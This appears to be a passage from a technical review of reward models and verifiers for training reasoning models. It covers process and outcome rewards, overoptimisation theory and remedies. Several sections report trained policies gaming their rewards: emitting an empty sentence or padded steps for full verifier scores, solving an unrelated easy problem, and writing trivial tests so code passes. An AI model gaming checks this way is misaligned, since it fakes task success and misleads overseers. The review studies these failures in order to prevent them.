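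Training reinforces everything the model wrote before a correct prediction, including its step labels. If careful checking leads to better predictions, the model should learn to check carefully. Training on only 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2.

Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

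information about the steps ≥ H(D|R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D|Y,R)

H(D|R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D after the model has read the solution but before it reasons. H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate P_e. H(D|Y,R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the model were also given the correct step labels Y. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely before reasoning, so H(D|R) is 1 bit. An error rate of 10% subtracts 0.47 bits, and if the step labels almost settle the outcome, the last term might subtract another 0.1. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

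The bound also indicates when the method should fail, and the experiments agree with it in three respects:

- **Without written reasoning, it barely works.** A version that output only labels gained 0.7 points on ProcessBench, compared with 13.9 for the same model when it reasoned first.
- **A weaker model can take a shortcut.** One older model kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its step labels got worse, so developers can't use outcome accuracy alone to monitor step checking.
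- **The gains are smaller when steps don't settle the outcome.** On records of AI agents using tools, the same 4-billion-parameter model improved from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

The last result is the most relevant to decomposed tasks. A climate report, for example, can fail by leaving out an important intervention even if every sentence in it is correct.

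Training made the model much better at finding errors but only slightly better at choosing answers. In a best-of-8 test, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 73.3%.

### Labels from a proof checker

Mathematical proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, but a program such as the widely used Lean can check them if they are written in a formal language. In *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues asked a language model to write each step of a proof in both English and Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. English steps before the first rejected Lean step were labelled "correct", and the rest "incorrect". A second model tried to identify rejections caused only by faulty Lean code. This produced about 152,000 step labels across 10,634 proofs without human annotation.

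"Correct" labels are more reliable than "incorrect" ones. If Lean accepts a step, the formal version is proved, and the remaining risk is that the English version means something different. But Lean can also reject a step that is mathematically sound. When another model audited an early version of the data, it disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers removed the least reliable kinds of rejection, but in the two largest kinds they kept, the auditing model classified 13 of 30 rejected steps as sound.

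Training on these labels still helped. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, compared with 48.2% before training and 60.3% after the same amount of training on PRM800K. It also outperformed the PRM800K verifier on three of four outside benchmarks. The exception was ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The comparison by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues doesn't separate the benefit of Lean's labels from that of practising on proofs.

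Selecting good proofs was harder than labelling them. The Lean-trained verifier picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time from 16 attempts at problems of International Mathematical Olympiad level, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

The following ProcessBench scores show how far verifiers have come, though the tests used different prompts and base models:

| Verifier | Source of training signal | F1 | Reported by |
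|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, scores only | Sampled continuations | 28.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 7B model, scores only | People | 56.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 14B model, verdicts only | Majority of 16 model checks | 67.5 | Rahman and colleagues |
| 4B model that reasons first | Lean | 74.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| 4B model that reasons first | People | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
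| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | No training for this task | 84.7 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| 4B model that reasons first | Final outcomes only | 85.2 | Fan and colleagues |

Training on the same human labels, from 2023, produced a score of 56.5 with an older base model and 83.0 with a newer one. The newer model already scored 74.3 before this training, so much of the recent progress comes from models that reason better rather than from better labels. A small trained verifier now roughly matches a large commercial model on these short problems, and its main advantage is probably its lower running cost. The commercial models are well ahead on the Olympiad-level proofs, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% at judging whether a proof was fully correct and the Lean-trained verifier scored 66.4%.

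### Correctness and preference compared

The main advantage of correctness labels is that developers can use them to judge a single output. A developer can reject any step with a score below 0.8, or send it to a person, without generating a second version. Comparisons alone don't allow this, because they provide no pass mark.

Labelling a step right or wrong requires a definite answer, and even mathematics has borderline cases. Lightman and colleagues needed a neutral label for steps that were valid but unhelpful. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, while the Lean-based labels can count it as an error even when the claim is true. A verifier trained under one convention scores lower when tested under the other.

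Most subtasks in a climate report would be harder to label. "Households waste more food than restaurants" is true or false, at least for a given country and year, but whether "Reducing food waste is one of the most promising interventions" is right depends on how people weigh cost, speed and political difficulty. Annotators who had to mark the second claim right or wrong would each have to choose their own standard, as graders do. They could more easily say which of two lists of interventions is more useful.

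Comparisons also reveal omissions better than line-by-line marking does. If one answer mentions the cost of a policy and another doesn't, a person reading both can see what is missing, while someone marking the second answer line by line might find nothing wrong with it.

A mixed approach seems sensible for many decomposed tasks. People could mark factual claims in the leaf subtasks right or wrong, and compare outputs where the work calls for judgement about emphasis or priorities. This would have suited the book summaries, where people could have marked "Mo dies in the crash" right or wrong and compared summaries on how much importance they gave her death.

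### Ranking steps against each other

In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li (2024) objects that the standard loss classifies each step separately and so ignores how steps depend on one another. Li instead gives each step a Q-value, the expected eventual success after taking that step, and trains the model to put these values in the right order. A correct step should usually raise the chance of success because there is less left to get wrong, and an error should lower it sharply.

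Li reports that this method outperforms classification with several policies and base models. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tests the ranking loss alongside two standard losses and describes it as penalising steps in the wrong order and accounting for the size of the gaps between them.

This kind of ranking orders steps by whether they are correct or likely to succeed, rather than by which output people prefer, so developers still need labels or known answers. To the extent that the loss depends only on the gaps between scores, it doesn't determine their absolute level, and developers would again have to calibrate the scores before applying a pass mark. Ranking may therefore suit a search that chooses among possible next steps better than a check that must accept or reject a single step.

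## The case for rewarding only what can be checked without a learned judge

Developers use comparisons and step labels to train a model that judges other models' work, but that model makes mistakes. They can avoid using such a model by rewarding only results that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a prominent example, R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked solutions.

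For a mathematics problem, a program compared R1-Zero's final answer with a known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, it ran R1-Zero's code on a set of tests. A second reward of equal weight encouraged the model to mark where its reasoning ended and its answer began. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other methods, although none of this was rewarded directly. Guo and colleagues had suspected that making a model reason as people do would keep it from finding better methods. Step labels could have the same effect if annotators mark down an approach they don't recognise.

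This is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without anyone judging its steps. The checks take little human time, and persuasive writing doesn't affect their results. But they are only as good as the answer key or the tests. For 7,655 programming problems without public tests, the researchers had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. They kept tests that correct solutions passed and that exposed faulty ones. A learned model helped build the check, but it didn't judge the solutions.

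### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

The DeepSeek researchers tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons they gave:

- **Steps are hard to define.** A line of algebra is an obvious unit, but general reasoning has no natural divisions.
- **Steps are hard to label.** It is difficult to decide whether an intermediate step is correct.
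- **The policy exploits the score.** The researchers considered this inevitable with a learned step reward, and retraining the reward model in response takes more computing power and complicates the training.

Long reasoning makes labelling harder, because a model may later correct what it wrote. Guo and colleagues give this as a reason the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer. Suppose a model solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 18, then corrects this to 3x = 15 and gets x = 5. The labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues gives a 0 to everything from the first major mistake onwards, including the correction and the right answer.

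The first objection is weaker for decomposed tasks, because splitting the task already defines each subtask's input and output. The second has weakened in mathematics, where verifiers now find errors much more reliably than they did in early 2025. The third applies to any learned score, including one trained on comparisons, so it is the most serious for the methods discussed so far.

### How a final reward affects individual steps

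R1-Zero wrote 16 outputs for each question during training. The algorithm then calculated how much better or worse each output did than the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct output gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, and training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely.

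A single output can't show which of its steps helped, but comparing outputs across the group gives some indication. Suppose a useful step appears in three of the correct outputs and three of the wrong ones. Its advantages add up to 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about 3.5, so it becomes more likely. A phrase that appears in all 16 outputs gets a total of zero. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

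Rewarding only the final answer gives every token in an output the same credit, so it also reinforces bad steps that come before a right answer, such as "there are 2 days in a day". Training will eventually discourage a mistake that usually leads to wrong answers, but nothing in the reward will remove one that rarely does. This may explain the many reasoning errors that Uesato and colleagues found after training on final answers alone. Developers who need only the answer may not mind these errors, but people who rely on the explanation would.

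*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) divides the credit more finely without using step labels. It estimates how sensitive the model's final answer is to each earlier token, and gives more influential tokens larger updates. Across five models and six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher than with equal credit. But an influential step can be false, and if the answer still turns out right, this method could reinforce that step more strongly than equal credit would.

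### What Jia and colleagues prove

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, the difference in data needed between giving one reward for a long chain of steps and rewarding every step is smaller than researchers had assumed, even though the single reward seems to contain much less information.

In their setting, every action in every situation has a true reward. Process data record each of these rewards, and outcome data record only their total. Jia and colleagues look for a reward function whose step rewards add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. They then use it to fill in the missing step rewards, so that any algorithm designed for process data can use the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most a constant times:

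H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(M/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded chains, and M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the policy being evaluated takes an action in a situation to how often the policy that produced the data did.

One example is a chain of 20 steps with two options at each step. The old policy, which generated the data, chooses at random, and the new policy, which is being evaluated, always chooses the first option. If the situation depends only on the step number, C is 2, because the new policy chooses the first option twice as often as the old one. But the chance that the old policy would produce the new policy's whole chain is only one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The theorem requires coverage only of single actions,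 whereas many earlier analyses required coverage of whole chains, which can become exponentially harder as chains get longer.

Step rewards can be recovered from totals, apart from constant errors that cancel, when many different beginnings lead to the same situation and many different endings follow it. An overestimate at one step can cancel an underestimate at another in a single total, but errors that vary can't cancel in every combination of beginning and ending. Constant errors can, such as a reward that is always 0.1 too high at the first step and 0.1 too low at the second, but they do no harm because they leave every policy's total unchanged.

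The result extends to people's choices between pairs of whole chains, if those choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound then includes an extra factor of V · e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 110,000 when V is 5. It grows because people nearly always choose a chain that is far better than the other, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

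### What the theorem leaves open

The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models because a model's situation normally includes all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. In the 20-step example, C would rise from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss training on individual tokens. Independent subtasks fit the theorem better, because the question about food waste has the same input whatever the answer to the one about coordination between nations. But the theorem would still require the report's value to equal the sum of the values of its parts.

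The bound also allows a large difference in practice. To keep the error fixed, n may have to grow as fast as H³, so a chain ten times longer could require up to 1,000 times as many examples. The real requirement may be much lower, but the theorem rules out only an exponential disadvantage.

Two other costs are outside the theorem:

- **Computation.** The theorem counts examples, not the computing power needed to find the best-fitting reward function. The algorithm that then uses the filled-in rewards may also perform poorly. Jia and colleagues attribute any observed advantage of process supervision to such algorithmic limitations, but developers have to work with the algorithms they have.
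- **Exploration.** The data already exist and already cover the relevant actions. R1-Zero had to find correct answers by itself, and a question it never solved gave it no reason to prefer one attempt over another. Jia and colleagues leave data collected during training to future work.

The theorem also doesn't resolve the problem of right answers reached by wrong reasoning, because it assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the true step rewards. If people value sound reasoning but the program checks only the answer, the two kinds of supervision reward different things, and more data won't remove the difference.

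### Using changes in the chance of success

Some step rewards are made from outcomes. *Math-Shepherd*, for example, scores a step by whether sampled continuations from it succeed. Jia and colleagues also prove that using the chance of success after each step as the reward can lead to a bad policy, but that using the change in that chance is safe.

Suppose a model can take route A, where it succeeds 80% of the time whatever it does next, or route B, where its next choice determines whether it succeeds. The current model makes that choice at random, so its chance of success on route B is 50%. It also chooses between the routes at random, so its overall chance of success is 65%. A better model would choose route B and then always make the right choice.

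| Route | Chance after first step | Chance after best second step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.35 |

Adding up the chance of success after each step favours route A, although route B can guarantee success. Adding up the changes in that chance favours route B, because the total is the final chance minus the starting chance. The choice between these sums matters for developers who use sampled continuations as rewards in training, but it doesn't affect best-of-n selection in the same way.

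### Checking intermediate results with a program

Code can sometimes check the intermediate work as well as the final answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) proposes a method that learns a program made of small operations, some of which use fine-tuned language models. The large base model doesn't change. Each operation has a typed contract, which specifies the types of its input and output and the conditions the output must satisfy.

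A contract may require that a tool call name an existing tool and pass arguments of the right type. Another may require that text taken from a document match it word for word. The system checks such deterministic contracts exhaustively. Other contracts concern meaning, such as whether a list of subtasks covers the original request. Bhat calls these empirical contracts, because an output can satisfy the stated condition and still be wrong.

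Learning works backward from the required output. The system finds operations that could produce an output of that type, then the inputs those operations need, and continues until it reaches the original input. When an operation breaks its contract, the system can locate where the program failed and discard that version.

Bhat reports that, on a coding benchmark and a test of customer-service-style dialogues, models using this method scored 27.8 points higher on average than models trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning models were published ones matched on training data or size, so the experiment didn't compare the methods under identical conditions. When Bhat kept the contracts but replaced the guided search with random sampling, the typical program's score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%, so the contracts alone can't account for the gain.

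Contracts would be useful in parts of a climate report. A contract could require a leaf subtask on food waste to give a quantity, a country, a year and a source. A program could then confirm that the number appears in the source and that any totals add up. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) uses a similar idea for questions about financial reports. Its checker examines intermediate arithmetic and where citations come from, without knowing the correct answers. Such checks catch invented figures, but a correctly copied figure may still be irrelevant or come from a poor study.

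Bhat excludes summarisation and open-ended writing from the method because their quality is a matter of judgement. Even an automatic check can be too slow. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took so long.

### Tasks without an automatic check

The final DeepSeek-R1 model also had to handle writing tasks and open-ended questions, so its developers brought back learned rewards. They trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, with another language model judging each pair four times. They used preference rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead the model to exploit the score.

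In that final stage, the model's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The learned reward probably helped most where programs couldn't check the work. But the judge that produced the reward model's training data used ArenaHard's prompt format, so the benchmark may overstate the improvement.

Even in mathematics, DeepSeek excluded proofs from its training problems because their correctness was hard to determine. *LeanPRM* suggests that proof checkers can now verify some of these proofs, but they cannot help with a question such as which climate policy deserves priority.

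A rubric can make this kind of judgement more specific by listing what a good answer should contain. A language model usually checks the answer against each item. A rubric for the food-waste question might give three points for an estimate of the emissions saved, two for the cost of the policy, and one for naming the country and year. An answer that omitted only the cost would score four out of six. Labels on each written step cannot penalise an omission in this way. The score also has a fixed maximum, unlike a comparison. A developer could also have a program check the simpler items.

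Someone still has to choose the rubric's items and their weights, and training may neglect anything the rubric omits. The model applying the rubric is a learned judge, so rubrics don't let developers check work without one. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, review rubrics alongside general reward models and language-model judges, and describe the scores from learned judges as proxies for what developers want. They also discuss rewarding agreement among a model's own answers, and warn that shared errors and exploitation become greater risks as rewards rely less on independent evidence.

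Researchers have returned to learned step rewards, although it is unclear whether large developers use them in their main training runs. Recent work, including that of Fan and colleagues and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, often gets the training signal from final outcomes or proof checkers instead of human step labels. Pala and colleagues still consider process reward models hard to scale. Rahman and colleagues, however, trained a better policy with an explaining verifier than with known answers. The verifier needed protection against exploitation, so this result answers DeepSeek's objection only where such safeguards work.

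## Whether the score stays accurate when a model is trained against it

A reward model that is accurate on a policy's ordinary outputs can still fail when the policy is trained against it. Training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring outputs, and the reward model overestimates the quality of an unusually large share of these. Overoptimisation begins when higher scores no longer correspond to better outputs, and it can continue until quality falls.

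### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a policy writes n answers to the question about food waste, and their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score for each answer is the true quality plus an independent error, which follows the same distribution. For an answer picked at random, the score is right on average. The reward model scores the better of two answers higher 75% of the time, close to the 73% agreement between researchers in the Reddit experiment.

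The answer that best-of-n selects may have won because it was good or because its error was large. Since quality and error vary equally here, each contributes half of the winning score on average. If m is the average of the highest of n draws from the same normal distribution, then:

winner's average score = √2 · m

winner's average quality = average overestimate = m / √2

With 16 answers, m is 1.77, so the winner scores 2.50 on average but has a true quality of only 1.25.

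| Answers (n) | Winner's average score | Average true quality | Average overestimate | Average true quality with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

The overestimate grows with n even though the reward model never changes. But quality grows too, so a developer would still be right to keep the highest-scoring answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that this holds whenever quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings an expected gain in quality of:

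variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This fraction is always positive. Errors of this kind make the gains smaller than they look, but they can't make quality fall.

Quality falls when some scoring errors are rare and very large. In the last column of the table, one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality. The chance of getting at least one such answer is under 2% with 16 answers and 63% with 1,000, and when one appears it almost always gets the highest score. Quality is therefore higher at n = 100 than at n = 1,000. An accuracy test on 500 pairs would include about one of these answers, so the problem would hardly affect the measured accuracy.

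Length can produce this kind of error. Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. This rule works until the policy produces answers longer than any in that data. The researchers had seen policies produce such answers in other experiments, even when a short answer would have been better.

### The first measurements

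Tracking the decline with human judges would have taken too many judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against the smaller models and compared their scores with the gold model's at every stage of optimisation.

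They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that improvement. The researchers fitted both separately for each method and reward model.

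The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 samples, the gain is a quarter lower than at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

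Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for the other. The methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal scores from the small reward model, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

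A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This is mildly reassuring for developers who want to use an old reward model with a newer policy. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that the formulas may fail for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

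The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgement, because it treats the gold judge as always right.

### What later studies changed

Some methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that they overoptimise too. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

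Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain in quality is at most:

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this model the comparisons give no information about any other output, so the optimal strategy is to pick the best of those 2pM.

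Once the KL budget K exceeds roughly ln(pM), increasing it further can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples.

To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the peak gain grew in proportion to √(ln M), as predicted, with an R² of 0.992 (a perfect fit would be 1). A rule based on ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but was slightly worse for larger reward models. One based on √M fitted much worse, at 0.803. The results were similar when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

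Returns on labelling therefore diminish steeply. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons makes √(ln M) only 40% larger. The experiment used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples that approximates reinforcement learning, so nobody has yet shown that the rule holds when a policy is trained. The proof's assumption is also restrictive, because developers use reward models to judge outputs that nobody has compared. The parameter p allows for some of this generalisation. A kind of subtask that differs greatly from the rest of the training data has a small p, so its score would support less optimisation.

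### Training against step scores

With a process reward model, a policy can exploit both the step scores and the rule that combines them. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this by training a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek had used to test R1-Zero. The policy's only reward was the process reward model's score. The researchers ran the experiment with two such models:

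| | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a solution | Score of the last step | Lowest step score |
| Reward reached | Above 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy on the training problems | Peaked at 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One sentence with no mathematics |

The paper's headline result, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines these two runs.

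The policy trained on the Qwen score learned to write only that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no wrong step, so its lowest step score is perfect. Omissions, such as leaving out the entire solution, are hard to penalise with correctness labels.

The Skywork score rewarded style. To measure how much, the researchers had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and rewording the solutions lowered it to 0.472. The paper attributes this drop of 0.169, which is 43% of the total gain of 0.395, to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning. If the policy still solved almost nothing, most of that share must also be error.

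In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording changed a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. A developer who had checked that model for sensitivity to style before training would have found almost none. The two tests used models of different sizes, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The experiment is a limited guide to normal training. The policy was small and the problems were very hard for it, so even a perfect verifier would have had few correct solutions to reward. Neither run rewarded correct final answers, which would have shown how much this policy could improve. The smaller Skywork model is also a weak verifier by current standards. It scores 36.4 on ProcessBench, according to Rahman and colleagues, while the best small verifiers of 2026 score about 85. Even so, a verifier should not give an empty answer a reward of 1.0. The results are good evidence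 that a policy can exploit step scores used alone, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the problems are manageable and the final answer is also checked.

Rahman and colleagues had more favourable conditions. Their 7-billion-parameter policy already solved about a third of the test problems before reinforcement learning, but it still exploited the verifier. When part of the reward depended on the share of steps marked correct, the policy padded its solutions with trivial steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step. Without rules about format, it learned to add an easy, unrelated problem after a failed attempt and solve that, which received full marks.

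The researchers corrected these problems by using penalties to control the number of steps, allowing only one answer per solution with nothing after it, and, for their main result, basing the reward only on the verifier's final verdict on the whole solution. A policy that chooses how to split up a climate report could similarly raise its average score by adding easy subtasks. Developers could prevent this by finalizing the list of subtasks before scoring begins.

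Rewarding a model's visible reasoning may also make that reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, this concern applied to some training of recent OpenAI models in which automated graders saw the reasoning.

### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to periodically pause training, have people compare the policy's latest outputs, and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. A quirk that was too rare to appear in the original data will be common in the new data if the policy has started to exploit it.

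Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gain becomes:

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement over a single round is βd log k. With natural logarithms, the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Even then, retraining doesn't remove the ordinary selection error in the first example, which is included in α.

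Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold judge. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the gains faded after the third, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every method they tested. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Starting each round from the original policy was reliable, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This supports Wu and colleagues' decision to restart from an imitation-trained model in the book experiment.

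Collecting new human comparisons is the best-supported remedy considered here, but it corrects only the reward model's errors in predicting what people prefer. If readers consistently prefer confident answers about food waste to accurate ones, each new round of comparisons will reinforce that preference in the reward model.

### KL limits

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At the same distance from the starting policy, it raised the small reward model's score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

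Stopping early is still useful, as DeepSeek found when it limited preference rewards to the end of training. It is hard to know when to stop, because the reward model's score usually keeps rising after quality has peaked. Aouad and colleagues show how the limit should grow with the data, but a developer still needs independent judgements of quality to find the right limit for a particular task. The policy's distance from its starting point is also an imperfect measure of risk, because a policy can change a great deal without affecting quality, or exploit a flaw in the reward model with a very small change.

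### Ensembles

Developers can train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. In the first example, averaging four reward models with independent errors would cut the variance of the error from 1 to 0.25. With 16 answers, the winner's true quality would rise from 1.25 to 1.58, and the overestimate would fall from 1.25 to 0.39.

Real reward models share some of their errors, because they learn from the same people and often start from the same base model. If half the variance of the error is shared by all four, the winner's quality rises only to 1.39 and the overestimate is still 0.87. Adding more models can't remove the shared half. Ensembles have also had modest results in experiments. According to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Wolf and colleagues tried both the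 average and the lowest score across reward models from successive rounds, and neither removed overoptimisation completely.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process reward models that fail in different ways. Their two models did, since one rewarded elaborate nonsense and the other rewarded an empty sentence. But they didn't train a policy against both models together, and such a policy might have found an output that both scored highly.

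### Scores built from separate features

A compositional preference model splits the judgement itself. A language model scores an output on several named features, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, and developers fit a weight to each feature so that the weighted total predicts people's comparisons:

score = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · relevance + w₃ · clarity

The total has only a few weights to fit, so it can't fit accidental patterns in the comparisons as easily as a large network can. Developers can also see which feature's score is rising during training. If clarity scores for the food-waste answers keep improving while accuracy scores do not, developers can reduce the weight on clarity or cap it.

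A compositional reward model can still be exploited because a learned judge scores each feature, and a policy can concentrate on whichever score is easiest to raise. When Rahman and colleagues combined a final verdict with the share of correct steps, the policy inflated that share by padding. Controlling for one known feature may not help much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a correction for length didn't reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse. Neither result directly tests a compositional model, but both suggest that its main benefit is making exploitation easier to notice.

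### Rewarding each step by approval

Sometimes the model being trained exploits the score over several steps, each of which looks acceptable alone. A model writing the climate report might first choose easy questions and then answer them perfectly. If its reward depends on the answers, training will also encourage it to choose easy questions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it, while MONA rewards it only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later:

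ordinary training: maximise r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

MONA, at step i: maximise rᵢ + aᵢ

Here r is the reward for each step, T is the number of steps, and aᵢ is the overseer's approval of step i. The overseer would read the list of climate questions and judge whether answering them would make a good report. The score for the answers would not affect the reward for choosing the questions, so the model would gain nothing from choosing easy questions unless the overseer mistakenly approved them.

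The approval must not depend on what happened after the action. This rules out labels from sampled continuations, because they measure whether a step led to success. Farquhar and colleagues found that the exploitation could return when approval depended on outcomes.

In one experiment comparing MONA with ordinary training, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set where every test had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA led to a lower measured reward but much better code. The result held over ten training runs per method, though each task had only two steps and the researchers had designed the tasks to make this kind of exploitation possible.

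The book experiment already used half of MONA's method. No reward passed between subtasks, so the model couldn't gain by writing leaf summaries that made the next summary's score easier to inflate. But labellers didn't judge whether a leaf summary would be useful for the summaries above it, and MONA would add that judgement.

MONA doesn't help when a single output deceives the overseer. A leaf answer about food waste that sounds convincing but is wrong will still earn a high reward, so developers need some other way to keep the score for each subtask accurate.

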